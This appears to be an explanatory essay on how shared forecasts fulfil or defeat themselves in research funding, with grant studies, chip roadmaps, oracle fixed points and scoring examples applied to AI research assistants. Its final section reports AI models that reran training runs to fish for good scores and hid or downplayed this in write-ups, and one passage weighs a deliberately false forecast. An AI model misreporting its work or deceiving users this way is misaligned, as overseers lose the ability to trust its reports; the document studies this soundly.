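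| Later outcome | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the midcareer grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won the midcareer grant | 10% | 26% |
| Were full professors in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Within eight years, the narrow winners had received more than twice as much grant money as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000, not counting the first grant.

Bol and colleagues found no jump at the funding line in publications, citations or the h-index, which combines the two. This makes it less likely that later panels were impressed by good research that the first grant had paid for. The panels may instead have treated the earlier award as a sign of quality. Bol and colleagues also point out that the grant may have given winners the time and resources to write a better second proposal.

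Part of the gap arose because narrow winners applied for the midcareer grant more often than narrow losers did. Dividing wins by applications gives a success rate of about 44% for the narrow winners and 25% for the narrow losers. If the winners had applied as often as they did but succeeded at the losers' rate, about 15% of them would have won the second grant, instead of 26%. The extra applications therefore account for about 5 of the 16 percentage points, or about 8 if they are counted at the winners' success rate. Neither figure is exact, because the people who chose to reapply after losing may have differed from those who reapplied after winning.

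Vincent Traag and colleagues at the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) repeated the analysis on a much larger scale in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, using more than 100,000 applications to 14 programs run by six funders in four countries. Across all applicants, 26% of those who won early funding won funding again later, while 15% of those who missed out the first time won funding later. Among applicants near the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%, and they estimated about a 9% chance that winning had no positive effect for this group. Most of the 11-point gap among all applicants therefore reflects differences that existed before the first decision.

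The effect is much smaller than in the Dutch program, and it seems to come from persistence. RoRI's own summary of the study attributes it largely to earlier winners applying more often. In the researchers' statistical model, an applicant of average quality had a 36% chance of reapplying within five years after winning and 29% after losing. These figures may exaggerate the difference, since the researchers could follow people only within one funder. Somebody who lost and then applied elsewhere counts as having given up. (Some narrow losers who do reapply later outperform the winners, a pattern that Traag and colleagues mostly attribute to which losers choose to reapply.)

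### Real success and recognition

People often explain the Matthew effect first by saying that evaluators judge established researchers more favorably. *Individual Research Behaviors and Research Funding Acquisition Across Fields and Career Periods* describes a "halo effect", in which past awards and a well-known institution influence the people evaluating a new proposal. Merton's own explanation, as *Gender gaps in research productivity and recognition among elite scientists* recounts it, was that researchers choose what to read partly by the author's reputation, so two publications of equal merit can receive unequal recognition.

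Traag and colleagues found little evidence of a halo effect in grant reviews. In their main model, earlier funding slightly lowered later review scores, although the result varied with the funder and the assumptions. This doesn't rule out a halo effect in the Dutch program, and they didn't study how people judge a fashionable research direction. But their findings make kinder judgment a less certain explanation than persistence, at least for grants.

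A grant can also bring researchers more recognition without making their research more successful. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* reports that early grants to British medical researchers led to more research income later but made no difference to other academic outputs in the sample as a whole. But women who won grants improved their citations and influence more than women who did not. Citations are hard to interpret here because they could rise when the work gets better or when more people notice it.

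How a forecast can help direction A succeed depends on what counts as success. If A succeeds when a method passes a fixed test, run by somebody who doesn't know which method was the favorite, the forecast can help only by improving the work. If A succeeds when it attracts funding and citations, the forecast can come true without anybody learning anything new about nature or machines. Adoption falls between these two. A method that everyone uses may benefit from better tools and more people fixing its bugs, but its popularity alone doesn't show that it was the better idea.

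### Two accurate forecasts for the same direction

When these channels are strong enough, a direction can have more than one accurate forecast. Take the response function from the bank example, and let p now be the announced success rate for a large batch of similar projects in one direction:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. Suppose the assistant announces a forecast, people adjust their effort, and the assistant then uses the success rate it has just observed as its next forecast. Starting at 55% leads to a real rate of 53.8%, so the next forecast is slightly lower. Fewer people join, and the rate falls again. Starting at 65% leads to a real rate of 66.0%, and the forecasts rise. The two cases develop as follows:

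| Rounds completed | Forecast after starting at 55% | Forecast after starting at 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 65% |
| 5 | 45% | 72% |
| 10 | 22% | 83% |
| 15 | 10% | 89% |

The slope of f explains the split. Close to a fixed point, each round multiplies the forecast's distance from that point by roughly the slope there. The slope is 0.4 at 10% and 0.64 at 90%, so small errors shrink and the forecast settles. At 60% the slope is 1.225, so an error grows by more than a fifth each round. A forecast of exactly 60% would stay there in theory, but in practice chance would move it. In a batch of twenty projects with a real success rate of 60%, exactly twelve succeed only about 18% of the time, and any other result moves the next forecast above or below 60%.

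The opening forecasts of 55% and 65% were each about one percentage point from the real success rate, so someone checking the first round would have called both assistants accurate. After fifteen rounds, nearly nine in ten projects succeed in one direction, compared with about one in ten in the other.

Scoring forecasts for accuracy doesn't favor the high forecast over the low one. A correct forecast q has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q), which is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so an assistant that oversees a string of failures gets the same score as one that oversees a string of successes. The middle point has a worse score, 0.24.

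In other examples, the scores would favor one end for reasons unrelated to the value of the research. With stable points at 5% and 80%, the expected scores would be about 0.05 and 0.16. Lower scores are better, so the 5% forecast would score better, because near-certain failure is easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that, under a strictly proper scoring rule, the best-scoring fixed point for a yes-or-no question is always the lowest or the highest one. Which one scores best depends on the scoring rule and the probabilities.

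### Why an honest oracle still has a choice to make

Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein describe the same difficulty for AI systems that only answer questions, which AI safety researchers call oracles. Oracles are appealing because they take no other actions, so they might be safe even if nobody has managed to give them good goals. Their example is a highly trusted oracle that predicts the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, so prices move as predicted. Either prediction would be correct, so telling the oracle to be accurate doesn't determine which one it should give.

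One could tell the oracle to choose the answer that is better for people. But then it would need to know what is good for people and act on that knowledge, which its designers hoped to avoid by building an oracle instead of an agent. A research assistant whose forecast could bring about either a 10% or a 90% success rate would similarly need a view about whether the direction deserves the effort.

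Hudson and Treutlein would prefer an oracle that ignores the consequences of its own prediction. If it treats the rest of the world as fixed, only one forecast fits that world. They worry that nobody knows how to train a system to do this reliably. Even a system that doesn't recognize its own influence might model a copy of itself in the world it is predicting and end up at a fixed point anyway. Which fixed point it reached could depend on details of its training or where its calculation started.

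Hudson and Treutlein also give a partly reassuring reply. A prediction influences outcomes through people's reactions, and people usually won't help bring about an outcome they can see is bad for them. The reply is weakest when each person is better off following the crowd, even though everyone would be better off if the crowd changed course. This can happen when people sell shares in a falling market, or when researchers leave a direction because its conferences, tools and jobs are disappearing.

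We don't know how common such directions are. But if a higher forecast never lowers the chance of success, two fixed points can't be further apart than the total amount by which forecasts can move that chance. For a direction to have stable fixed points at 10% and 90%, forecasts must be able to move its chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. Winning the Dutch grant moved the chance of a later grant by 16 points, and the effect in Traag and colleagues' data was about 3 points. Those figures concern people's careers rather than research results, and advice that every laboratory follows could have a much larger effect than one grant. Still, they give no reason to expect widely separated stable fixed points in ordinary research. Such fixed points seem more likely for questions about adoption.

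### The semiconductor roadmaps

Computer chip companies openly planned around a forecast for many years. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later cofounded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he slowed the rate to a doubling every two years. Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, argues that no law of physics required this pattern. Through the 1980s, companies kept to something like Moore's schedule because they expected their competitors to do so, and falling behind would have been costly. Flamm calls this a "self-reinforcing expectations mechanism". Moore later said that his law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress" (quoted in van Gerven, *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*).

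In the 1990s the chip industry made the coordination formal. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) describes a 1992 workshop where about 200 people from companies, universities and government worked out what chipmaking would need over the next 15 years. Eleven groups covered subjects such as lithography, which prints the circuit patterns, and packaging. A new generation of chips needs all of these technologies at about the same time, so a supplier has little reason to finish a machine years before the materials for it exist. Many organizations used the resulting roadmap to set their investment priorities. When it showed that spending on design, testing and packaging lagged, the board of SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers, ordered new work in those areas.

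The next roadmap, in 1994, assumed that Moore's law would continue for another 15 years. Many experts doubted this, but the participants could not agree on a slower rate. So the organizers kept the old rate, which had begun as an extrapolation, as the schedule that everyone could most easily share.

The roadmaps were not simply self-fulfilling, though, because the industry twice moved faster than scheduled. The 1994 roadmap projected a new generation of manufacturing technology every three years, but the next one arrived a year early. The 1999 roadmap forecast a return to a slower cycle, but the industry again took only two years. Flamm thinks the announcements may have accelerated the industry by convincing suppliers that faster change was coming, but he also points to competition from Korea and Taiwan, and doubts that anyone can separate the causes.

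A shared expectation also could not remove every limit. According to HPCwire, the final international roadmap predicted that the traditional method of shrinking transistors would become uneconomical in 2021, but that Moore's law would continue by other means.

Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, calls the law a self-fulfilling prophecy. By Biggs's stricter definition, the roadmaps were closer to a plan, because the people at the workshops knew they were trying to bring about the schedule they were writing down.

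### When influence is worth having

The roadmaps also show why someone might want a forecast to influence what companies do. Flamm estimates that if the industry moved from a three-year to a two-year cycle, and chip designers kept saving space at their historical rate, the cost of a component would fall by 41% a year instead of 30%. After six years, a component would cost about 4% of its original price instead of 12%. If coordination produced even part of that gain, it was worth far more than an accurate forecast of what companies would have done without it.

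This argument works when, for example, each of the six-person team's two directions needs a critical mass of people. Suppose either direction has an 80% chance of success with five people, 20% with three, and none with one. If the team splits evenly, an assistant can truthfully give both directions 20%, and the team can expect 0.4 successes. If the assistant announces 80% for A and five people work on it as a result, that forecast is also true, and the expected number of successes doubles to 0.8. Gathering on A would still be better than splitting evenly if B's chance with five people were 95%. The team would then expect 0.15 fewer successes than if five people worked on B, but an even split would lower the expected number by 0.55.

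The conclusion reverses if people can make progress separately. Suppose each person makes one independent attempt with a 20% chance of success, as in the first example. With three attempts at each direction, the expected number of directions that work is 0.98. With five at A and one at B, it is 0.87. Concentrating the team on A makes A look better but lowers the expected total. A forecast that draws everyone to one direction is therefore valuable when the work needs many people or compatible tools, and harmful when several small, separate attempts would be enough.

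The same caution applies to the 90% end of the response function. It is better than the 10% end for that direction, but f doesn't include what the extra people and money would have achieved elsewhere. Judging whether the influence was good requires counting the successes in all the affected directions.

People can also coordinate on a worse plan. Flamm warned that "what the roadmap gives, the roadmap can also take away", since competitors who agree on a pace could agree on a slow one. The chip companies at least met, argued over the schedule and sometimes ignored it. If thousands of researchers separately ask the same assistant which direction is promising, its answers could coordinate them just as strongly, even though they never discussed a plan and may not notice they are following one.

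## How a forecast can defeat itself

A widely shared forecast can also turn out wrong because it sends so many people toward a research direction or away from it. The response function f then falls as the announced probability p rises, over at least part of p's range. For example, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that when a navigation service predicts light traffic on a route, drivers switch to it and the traffic gets heavier.

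It is easy to confuse a self-defeating forecast with a pessimistic one that fulfills itself, because both can end in a failed project. The difference is whether people's reaction moves the outcome toward the forecast or away from it. If extra effort helps, there are four cases:

| Forecast of success | How people react | Likely result | The forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Put in more effort | Success | Fulfills itself |
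| High | Put in less effort | Failure | Defeats itself |
| Low | Put in less effort | Failure | Fulfills itself |
| Low | Put in more effort | Success | Defeats itself |

### Too many people in one direction

Extra effort doesn't always help the people who provide it. In the earlier example of independent attempts with a 20% chance each, doubling the attempts from five to ten raised the chance of at least one success from 67% to 89%. But if a different group makes each attempt and only the first to publish gets the credit, each group's chance of credit falls from about 13% to 9%. By attracting more groups, a forecast that somebody will solve the problem helps to fulfill itself, but a forecast that the problem is a good bet for any one group defeats itself.

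Larger communities also spend more time keeping up with each other. In one version of the model in *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026), knowledge advances at a speed of √(2N/π) with N researchers, so doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers. If a forecast of faster progress drew in that many, it would still come true in this model, but progress per researcher would fall by half.

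Crowding can also lower the quality of the work. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied biologists who determine protein structures and deposit them in a public database that grades each structure's quality. Structures with more scientific potential attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster and to a lower standard. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs put less weight on publishing first, which suggests that the race to publish was partly responsible. Hill and Stein estimate the cost of improving the low-quality structures at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since the database opened in 1971.

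In this case, the forecast was the scientists' own shared sense of which proteins were promising. They worked out the promising structures quickly, but anyone who expected the most promising ones to get the most careful work would have been wrong.

People who consult different AI assistants may still converge on the same research, because the models partly share preferences about it. The models may also make the same mistakes. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites evidence that the errors of leading models from four companies were highly correlated in chemistry and physics (above 0.8 for each pair), apparently because the models were trained on much of the same text.

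People don't always follow a crowd. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) models a population of "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same as others. Hermits make expectations self-defeating, as in traffic, while trackers make them self-fulfilling, as in bank runs. Researchers could be either. A student who worries that others will publish first may avoid a direction that many people are about to join, while a student who will soon need a job may choose it because others are joining.

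### Reassurance, warnings and rivals

A confident forecast can also take effort away. If an assistant says that an AI safety problem is nearly solved, a funder may move its money elsewhere, and students may choose problems that look less finished. The remaining work, such as checking that a method holds up outside the laboratory, may then go undone. This is a plausible inference, but we don't know how often it happens in research.

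People often give warnings in the hope that they will turn out wrong. An assistant might give a planned experiment a 20% chance of success because the dataset is too small, and the team might respond by collecting more data. There is evidence of this effect from schools. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes how public schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. In Wisconsin, students just below the cutoff were more likely to graduate than those just above it.

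Some people react to a forecast by trying to refute it. In his 1954 analysis of election forecasts, Herbert Simon allowed for an underdog effect, in which voters rally to the candidate who is behind in the polls. Similarly, a research group might work harder after an assistant gives its method a 10% chance of success. Rivals can also defeat a high forecast. If an assistant predicts that a new defense for AI models will withstand attack, anyone who wants to publish a successful attack has more reason to target it.

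### When no announced probability is correct

Suppose an assistant forecasts whether researchers will solve a safety problem within two years. If it announces a probability above 50%, researchers leave because they think others will solve the problem, and the real chance falls to 10%. If it announces 50% or less, they stay, and the real chance is 80%.

| Announced probability | What researchers do | Real chance | Error in the forecast |
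|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Stay | 80% | 70 points too low |
| 50% | Stay | 80% | 30 points too low |
| 51% | Leave | 10% | 41 points too high |
| 80% | Leave | 10% | 70 points too high |

The real chance is always either 10% or 80%, so only those two announcements could be correct. But announcing 80% makes the real chance 10%, and announcing 10% makes it 80%. Every possible announcement is wrong by at least 30 percentage points.

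Even with a perfect model of both the problem and the researchers, the assistant could still be unable to announce an accurate forecast. If it announced 30%, it could privately calculate that the real chance was 80%, but announcing 80% would make that figure false. Learning from results wouldn't help either. After announcing 80%, it would see about 10% of such problems solved and switch to 10%, then see 80% solved and switch back. Farina and Perdomo recall a similar example from the original work on performative prediction, in which a model that keeps retraining on the latest results alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

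The Brier score gives little guidance here. The best available announcement is 50%, with an expected score of 0.25. Announcing 51% instead worsens the expected score only to 0.258, even though it cuts the chance of solving the problem from 80% to 10%.

### The answer from 1954

The withdrawal example depends on the sudden jump at 50%. If f has no jumps, at least one correct public forecast exists. Grunberg and Modigliani showed this for prices in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Simon showed it for elections in a separate paper the same year. The same argument works for any probability.

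The gap between the real chance and the announced one is f(p) − p. Since the real chance f(p) is always between 0 and 1, the gap can't be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1. If f is continuous, the gap must therefore equal zero at some p from 0 to 1, however steeply f falls, and at that point f(p) = p.

For example, suppose researchers leave gradually. The real chance is 80% for any announcement up to 45%, then falls in a straight line to 10% at an announcement of 55%, and stays there. On the sloping part,

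f(p) = 0.8 − 7(p − 0.45),

and solving f(p) = p gives about 49.4%. If the assistant announces 49.4%, just enough researchers leave to make that the real chance.

This forecast can be hard to find even if the assistant knows it exists. If the assistant first announces 50%, which is about half a point too high, the real chance becomes 45%. If it then announces 45%, the real chance becomes 80%, and after that it alternates between 80% and 10%, as before. The slope of −7 means that each correction near the fixed point lands on the other side of it, about seven times as far away.

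To go straight to 49.4%, the assistant would have to know f, including how far people will believe it. Palacio-Vera considers these demands so strict that forecasters may never find the correct forecast even when one exists. In Palacio-Vera's own model, people also revise their expectations after being wrong. If enough of them are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible even when the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe it. That is somewhat reassuring about crowding, if researchers notice how crowded a direction is before they have spent years on it.

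*Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) considers a forecaster who tries to minimize squared error while a decision-maker reacts to the forecast. If the forecaster knows exactly how strong the reaction will be, the best forecast fully accounts for it and is right on average. When the strength is uncertain, the best forecast is generally biased, so a consistent bias in an assistant's forecasts isn't necessarily a sign of poor judgment.

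Announcing the correct forecast may also lead to a worse outcome than announcing a false one. In the gradual example, announcing the accurate figure of 49.4% leaves the problem with a 49.4% chance of being solved, while announcing 40% keeps everyone at work and makes the chance 80%. Someone who cares about the safety problem would prefer the false forecast, at least until researchers noticed the deception and stopped believing the assistant.

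A funding threshold breaks the continuity condition. Suppose one funder pays for most of the work on the problem and closes its program once the forecast passes 50%. The program has its whole budget at 50% and nothing at 50.1%, so f, the real chance of success, drops suddenly. If many researchers decided separately whether to leave, some would go at 40% and others at 70%, and f would be much smoother.

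A correct forecast can exist even when funding depends on a threshold. If a funder supports directions rated at 50% or more, and its money raises their chance of success from 20% to 70%, then f jumps upward at the threshold, and forecasts of 20% and 70% are both correct. The correct forecast disappears only when f jumps from above p to below it. This could happen when a funder withdraws from directions that look likely to succeed or supports ones that look likely to fail. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that randomized forecasts can still be calibrated in that case, though they may be useless.

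Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended the 1954 work to a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. In this model, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

### Rejected researchers who later did better

A grant rejection is somewhat like a low forecast that also withholds money, so the later careers of rejected applicants offer some evidence on whether discouragement makes people try harder. In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) followed junior scientists who had narrowly won or narrowly missed a major grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), worth $1.3 million on average over five years. Before the decision, the 561 narrow winners and 623 near misses were statistically indistinguishable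 on all eleven characteristics they compared, including publications and citations.

Among those who stayed in the NIH system, the two groups published about the same number of papers over the next ten years, but the near misses' papers had more impact. In the first five years, 16.1% of the near misses' papers were among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the narrow winners' papers. The near misses did this with $290,000 less NIH funding per person.

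Wang and colleagues concluded that weaker researchers dropping out could not fully explain why the near misses outperformed the narrow winners. They estimate that a near miss led to a 12.6% chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system. If mostly the weakest left, the average of those remaining would rise even if nobody improved. To test whether this explained the gap, they removed narrow winners who had published many papers but few highly cited ones, until both groups had lost the same share of people, and found that the near misses still did better.

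Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) retested this in the same replication that found a small Matthew effect. They also found that narrow losers who reapplied had published more highly cited papers between their two applications. Those papers received 6.35 times the average citations for their field and year, compared with 3.90 times for narrow winners. But when they included applicants who didn't reapply, the two groups' later papers did about equally well. The gap could therefore arise because losers with well-cited papers were especially likely to reapply.

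Removing weak winners can't fully correct for this kind of selection, because there may be too few winners whose papers are as highly cited as those of the losers who return. A public reviewer of *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* also noted that the setback effect seemed to come from only one of the six funders, the Austrian Science Fund. Traag and colleagues found no effect at any funder when they looked at ten years instead of five.

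The evidence that rejection drives people out is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves those who stay. This suggests that a discouraging judgment is more likely to fulfill itself than to defeat itself. But the rejected applicants also did not get funding, so neither study shows how people would react to a low forecast alone.

### A useful warning can score as an error

Return to the assistant that gives a planned experiment a 20% chance because the dataset is too small. Suppose this is exactly right, and that collecting more data would raise the chance to 80%. The assistant's expected Brier score depends on whether the team listens:

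| Assistant's forecast | What the team does | Real chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Ignores the warning | 20% | 0.16 |
| 20% | Collects more data | 80% | 0.52 |
| 80% | Runs the experiment as planned | 20% | 0.52 |

The assistant scores more than three times worse when the team takes its advice. It scores no better than an assistant that missed the problem and predicted 80%, even though the experiment is four times as likely to work after the warning. Over many such experiments, its calibration would also look terrible, because about 80% of those it had rated at 20% would succeed.

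The score is misleading because it compares a forecast about one experiment with the result of another. The 20% forecast was correct for the small dataset, but nobody ran that experiment. Making the forecast conditional on the team keeping its original plan would remove the mismatch.

A warning that fails to come true may also have been wrong from the start. An assistant that gave sound plans a 20% chance could produce the same record. Teams would make unnecessary changes, most of the experiments would succeed, and the assistant would appear to have saved them. Telling a useful warning from a false alarm requires evidence about what would have happened without it. The Wisconsin schools had such evidence, because students just above the cutoff had almost the same predicted chance of graduating as those just below it but did not qualify for the extra help.

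## What the feedback does to the assistant's track record

An assistant can build a good track record without being able to tell better research directions from worse ones, as long as people act on its forecasts. Suppose a funder is considering 100 equally good directions. Its assistant ranks them at random and forecasts a 50% chance of success for each of the top 20 and 5% for each of the rest. The funder pays for the top 20. Funding greatly improves a direction's chances, so half of the funded directions succeed, compared with 5% of the other 80, as the assistant forecast.

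Ten of the top 20 directions succeed, and so do four of the other 80, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.088. Forecasting the base rate of 14% for all 100 directions would score 0.120, so the assistant's score is about 27% better.

The assistant also does well on ranking. A common test, called the AUC (area under the curve), takes one success and one failure at random and checks how often the success had the higher forecast, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 50%. There are 14 × 86 = 1,204 possible pairs. The success had the higher forecast in 760 of them, the two tied in 404, and the failure had the higher forecast in 40, so the assistant scores (760 + 202)/1,204, or 80%.

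The assistant does know how much money helps, which it could have learned from last year's success rates. But it has no idea which directions deserve the money. If the funder had ignored the list and picked 20 directions for unrelated reasons, every direction would have had a 14% chance, whatever its rank:

| | Funder follows the list | Funder ignores the list |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the assistant's top 20 | 50% | 14% |
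| Success rate of the other 80 | 5% | 14% |
| Assistant's Brier score | 0.088 | 0.153 |
| Brier score for always forecasting 14% | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| How often a success outranks a failure | 80% | 50% |

Something similar happened at an American elementary school in the 1960s. Robert Rosenthal, a psychologist, and Lenore Jacobson, a school principal, gave teachers the names of pupils whom a test had supposedly identified as about to bloom intellectually. In fact, they had picked about 20% of the school at random. Eight months later, those pupils had gained more in IQ than the others. Psychologists still dispute how large and how general the effect is, but the predictions came true to some extent even though the list contained no information about which pupils would bloom.

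The more that effort changes the result, the better a random list looks. In the Dutch grant program described earlier, applicants just above the funding line had a 26% chance of winning a later grand, and those just below had 10%. If a funder gave grants to 20 of 100 such applicants at random, its list of winners would score 61% as a ranking of who would win a later grant, where guessing scores 50%. With the figures from Traag and colleagues' larger study, 20% and 18%, the list would score 51%. These figures are for grants, and nobody seems to have measured the same thing for research directions that an assistant recommended.

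### A better assistant with a worse score

An uninformed assistant can even outscore a well-informed one. Suppose now that half of the 100 directions are sound and half are flawed. With funding, sound directions succeed 80% of the time and flawed ones 20%. Without funding, the rates are 8% and 2%. The uninformed assistant's random top 20 contains ten of each on average, so its forecasts are as accurate as before.

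A second assistant correctly identifies every direction as sound or flawed, but the funder doesn't consult it, and it has no information about where the money will go. Its best forecasts are 22.4% for each sound direction and 5.6% for each flawed one.

| | Knows nothing, funder follows it | Knows which are sound, funder ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.088 | 0.113 |
| How often a success outranks a failure | 80% | 67% |
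| Expected successes if the funder follows it | 14 | 19.4 |

A funder who chose between the two assistants on past scores would keep the first and lose more than five successes a year. The first assistant scores higher only because the funder follows its advice. Any assistant whose advice the funder already follows would have the same advantage over a newcomer.

### Why a good record escapes challenge

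King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, explain why the people involved are unlikely to notice the feedback. They imagine police captains who receive the same daily predictions of crime hotspots, which a software bug has made random. Captain Deployment sends extra officers to the predicted hotspots, where they record more crime because more of them are there to see it. Captain Rotation uses the predictions only to share out the hard shifts fairly, without changing how many officers patrol each area.

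After a month, Captain Rotation sees that the predictions were no good and complains to the data scientists. Captain Deployment sees that they mostly came true and trusts them more than before. King and Mertens describe her mistakes as "errors without error signals". (A third captain, who sends officers away from the hotspots, finds out as quickly as Captain Rotation does, because the predictions fail.)

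Comparing forecasts with results is normally responsible, and it is often the only check available because nobody understands the system well enough to check its reasoning. But Captain Deployment's checking made things worse because it gave her a reason to rely more heavily on the software. King and Mertens call this a credibility feedback loop, and it can happen without any change to the software. If the data scientists also add the new crime figures to their data, the predictions start to change too.

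Organizations often separate the people who make predictions from the people who use them. An AI company can see what its assistant forecasts but usually not how a laboratory staffs its projects, and the laboratory has little idea how the assistant arrived at its forecasts. Neither is well placed to notice that the laboratory's staffing decisions are making the forecasts accurate.

The know-nothing assistant's record contains many results of this kind. Only about one of the 20 funded directions would have succeeded without money, so about nine of the ten successes depended on the ranking. If funding never causes a direction to fail, about 36 of the 76 unfunded directions that failed would have succeeded with it. King and Mertens call a forecast "transformative" when the outcome would have been different without it. By that definition, about 45 of these 100 forecasts were transformative, and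 all 45 look correct.

### A harmful model that still looks accurate

In medicine, a prediction model can harm patients while its accuracy holds steady or improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, the hospital builds a model to predict who will live at least six months and treats only those with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumors have worse prospects, so the hospital stops treating them, even though radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumors.

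Suppose, for illustration, there are 100 patients with slow tumors and 100 with fast tumors. When the hospital treated everybody, 70 of those with slow tumors and 50 of those with fast tumors survived six months. The model learned these rates and predicts 70% and 50%. Once the hospital follows the model, only 30 patients with fast tumors survive, so 20 more people die, while survival with slow tumors stays at 70. The chance that the model ranks a survivor above a patient who died rises from 60% to 70%, because survival now differs more between the two groups. The Brier score is 0.23 both before and after.

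Of these measures, only calibration gets worse, since patients whom the model gave a 50% chance of survival now survive 30% of the time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then it changed no outcomes, either because nobody's treatment changed or because treatment changed only where it made no difference. Staying calibrated is therefore a bad sign for a model meant to improve decisions.

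This doesn't contradict the know-nothing assistant's perfect calibration, because that assistant is calibrated only while the funder follows it. Showing that the assistant knows nothing would require results from a time when nobody followed it, and a team that has always consulted an assistant has no such results. The hospital could also lose its warning sign if it updated the model on the latest patients. The model would then predict 70% and 30%, its calibration would be perfect again, and its Brier score would improve to 0.21.

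The proofs cover a simple setting, in which patients differ in one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everybody or nobody. In this setting, a ranking score can improve because patients were harmed or because they were helped. If doctors used to treat everybody and now treat only patients with good prospects, a better score means that the untreated patients are doing worse. If they used to treat nobody, it means that the newly treated patients are doing better. An assistant's score could likewise rise because a research funder found new money for the projects the assistant ranked highly or because the funder cut everything else.

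The model's accuracy on old data doesn't affect whether this happens. In simulations with treatment effects of ordinary size, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose ranking score rose by more than ten percentage points. They also found helpful models whose scores fell, which might lead a hospital to withdraw them.

### Directions that nobody tries

Many research directions that an assistant rates poorly go untried, so nobody learns whether they would have worked. Machine learning researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which a decision informed by a forecast also determines which outcomes anyone observes. A bank never finds out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid their loans. King and Mertens give the example of doctors who withdraw life support after a test predicts a poor outcome. The patient dies, so the case can never show that the prediction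 was wrong.

Return to the original 100 equally good directions, and suppose that nobody tries 60 of the 80 unfunded ones. Somebody makes a small attempt at each of the other 20, and four succeed. That still gives four successes in 80, or 5%. The assistant's record now depends on which directions its users decide to count:

| Directions counted | Success rate | Assistant's Brier score | Brier score for always forecasting the success rate | How often a success outranks a failure |
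|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100, with untried ones as failures | 14% | 0.088 | 0.120 | 80% |
| The 40 that somebody tried | 35% | 0.216 | 0.228 | 66% |
| The 20 that the funder paid for | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 50% |

Most of the assistant's apparent skill came from the 60 directions that nobody tried. It showed no skill among the funded directions, because it gave them all the same forecast.

Counting an untried direction as a failure is sometimes right. If the question was whether anybody would publish a result within two years, the answer is no. But that doesn't settle whether the direction was worth trying, and a team can easily record the "no" and later remember it as an answer to that second question.

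The directions that people try despite a low forecast don't settle the matter either. Four of those 20 succeeded, but the people who tried them presumably had some reason to, such as an unpublished early result, so the other 60 might have done worse. They might also have done better with proper funding. Going by the results alone, anywhere from 4 to 64 of the 80 low-rated directions (5% to 80%) could have succeeded if somebody had tried them all, and more years of the same practice wouldn't narrow that range.

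### When the assistant also reports the result

AI systems that suggest what to try increasingly also run the experiments and write up the results. If the same system forecasts that a method will work, tests it and reports that it worked, its forecasting record is only as reliable as its reports.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI found serious problems with such reports. They gave two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new way of training language models, then compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 made no improvement.

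The models' own write-ups gave a better impression. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had both repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score, and their transcripts show that they recognized this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention them at all. Both also presented their methods as newer than they were.

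A few selectively reported reruns can make a forecasting record unreliable. Suppose a useless method has an even chance of beating the old one in any run. If a model makes five runs and reports only the best, the useless method will appear to win 97% of the time. An assistant that gave every useless method a 97% chance of winning would be perfectly calibrated against the reported results.

Owen and Bye's study shows that a model's results can be wrong in the direction that would make an optimistic forecast look correct. It doesn't show that models skew results toward their own predictions, because Owen and Bye didn't ask the models to forecast anything. The problem isn't limited to the two models they studied. *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon and US national laboratories found integrity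 defects in 114 of the 135 AI-written papers they examined.

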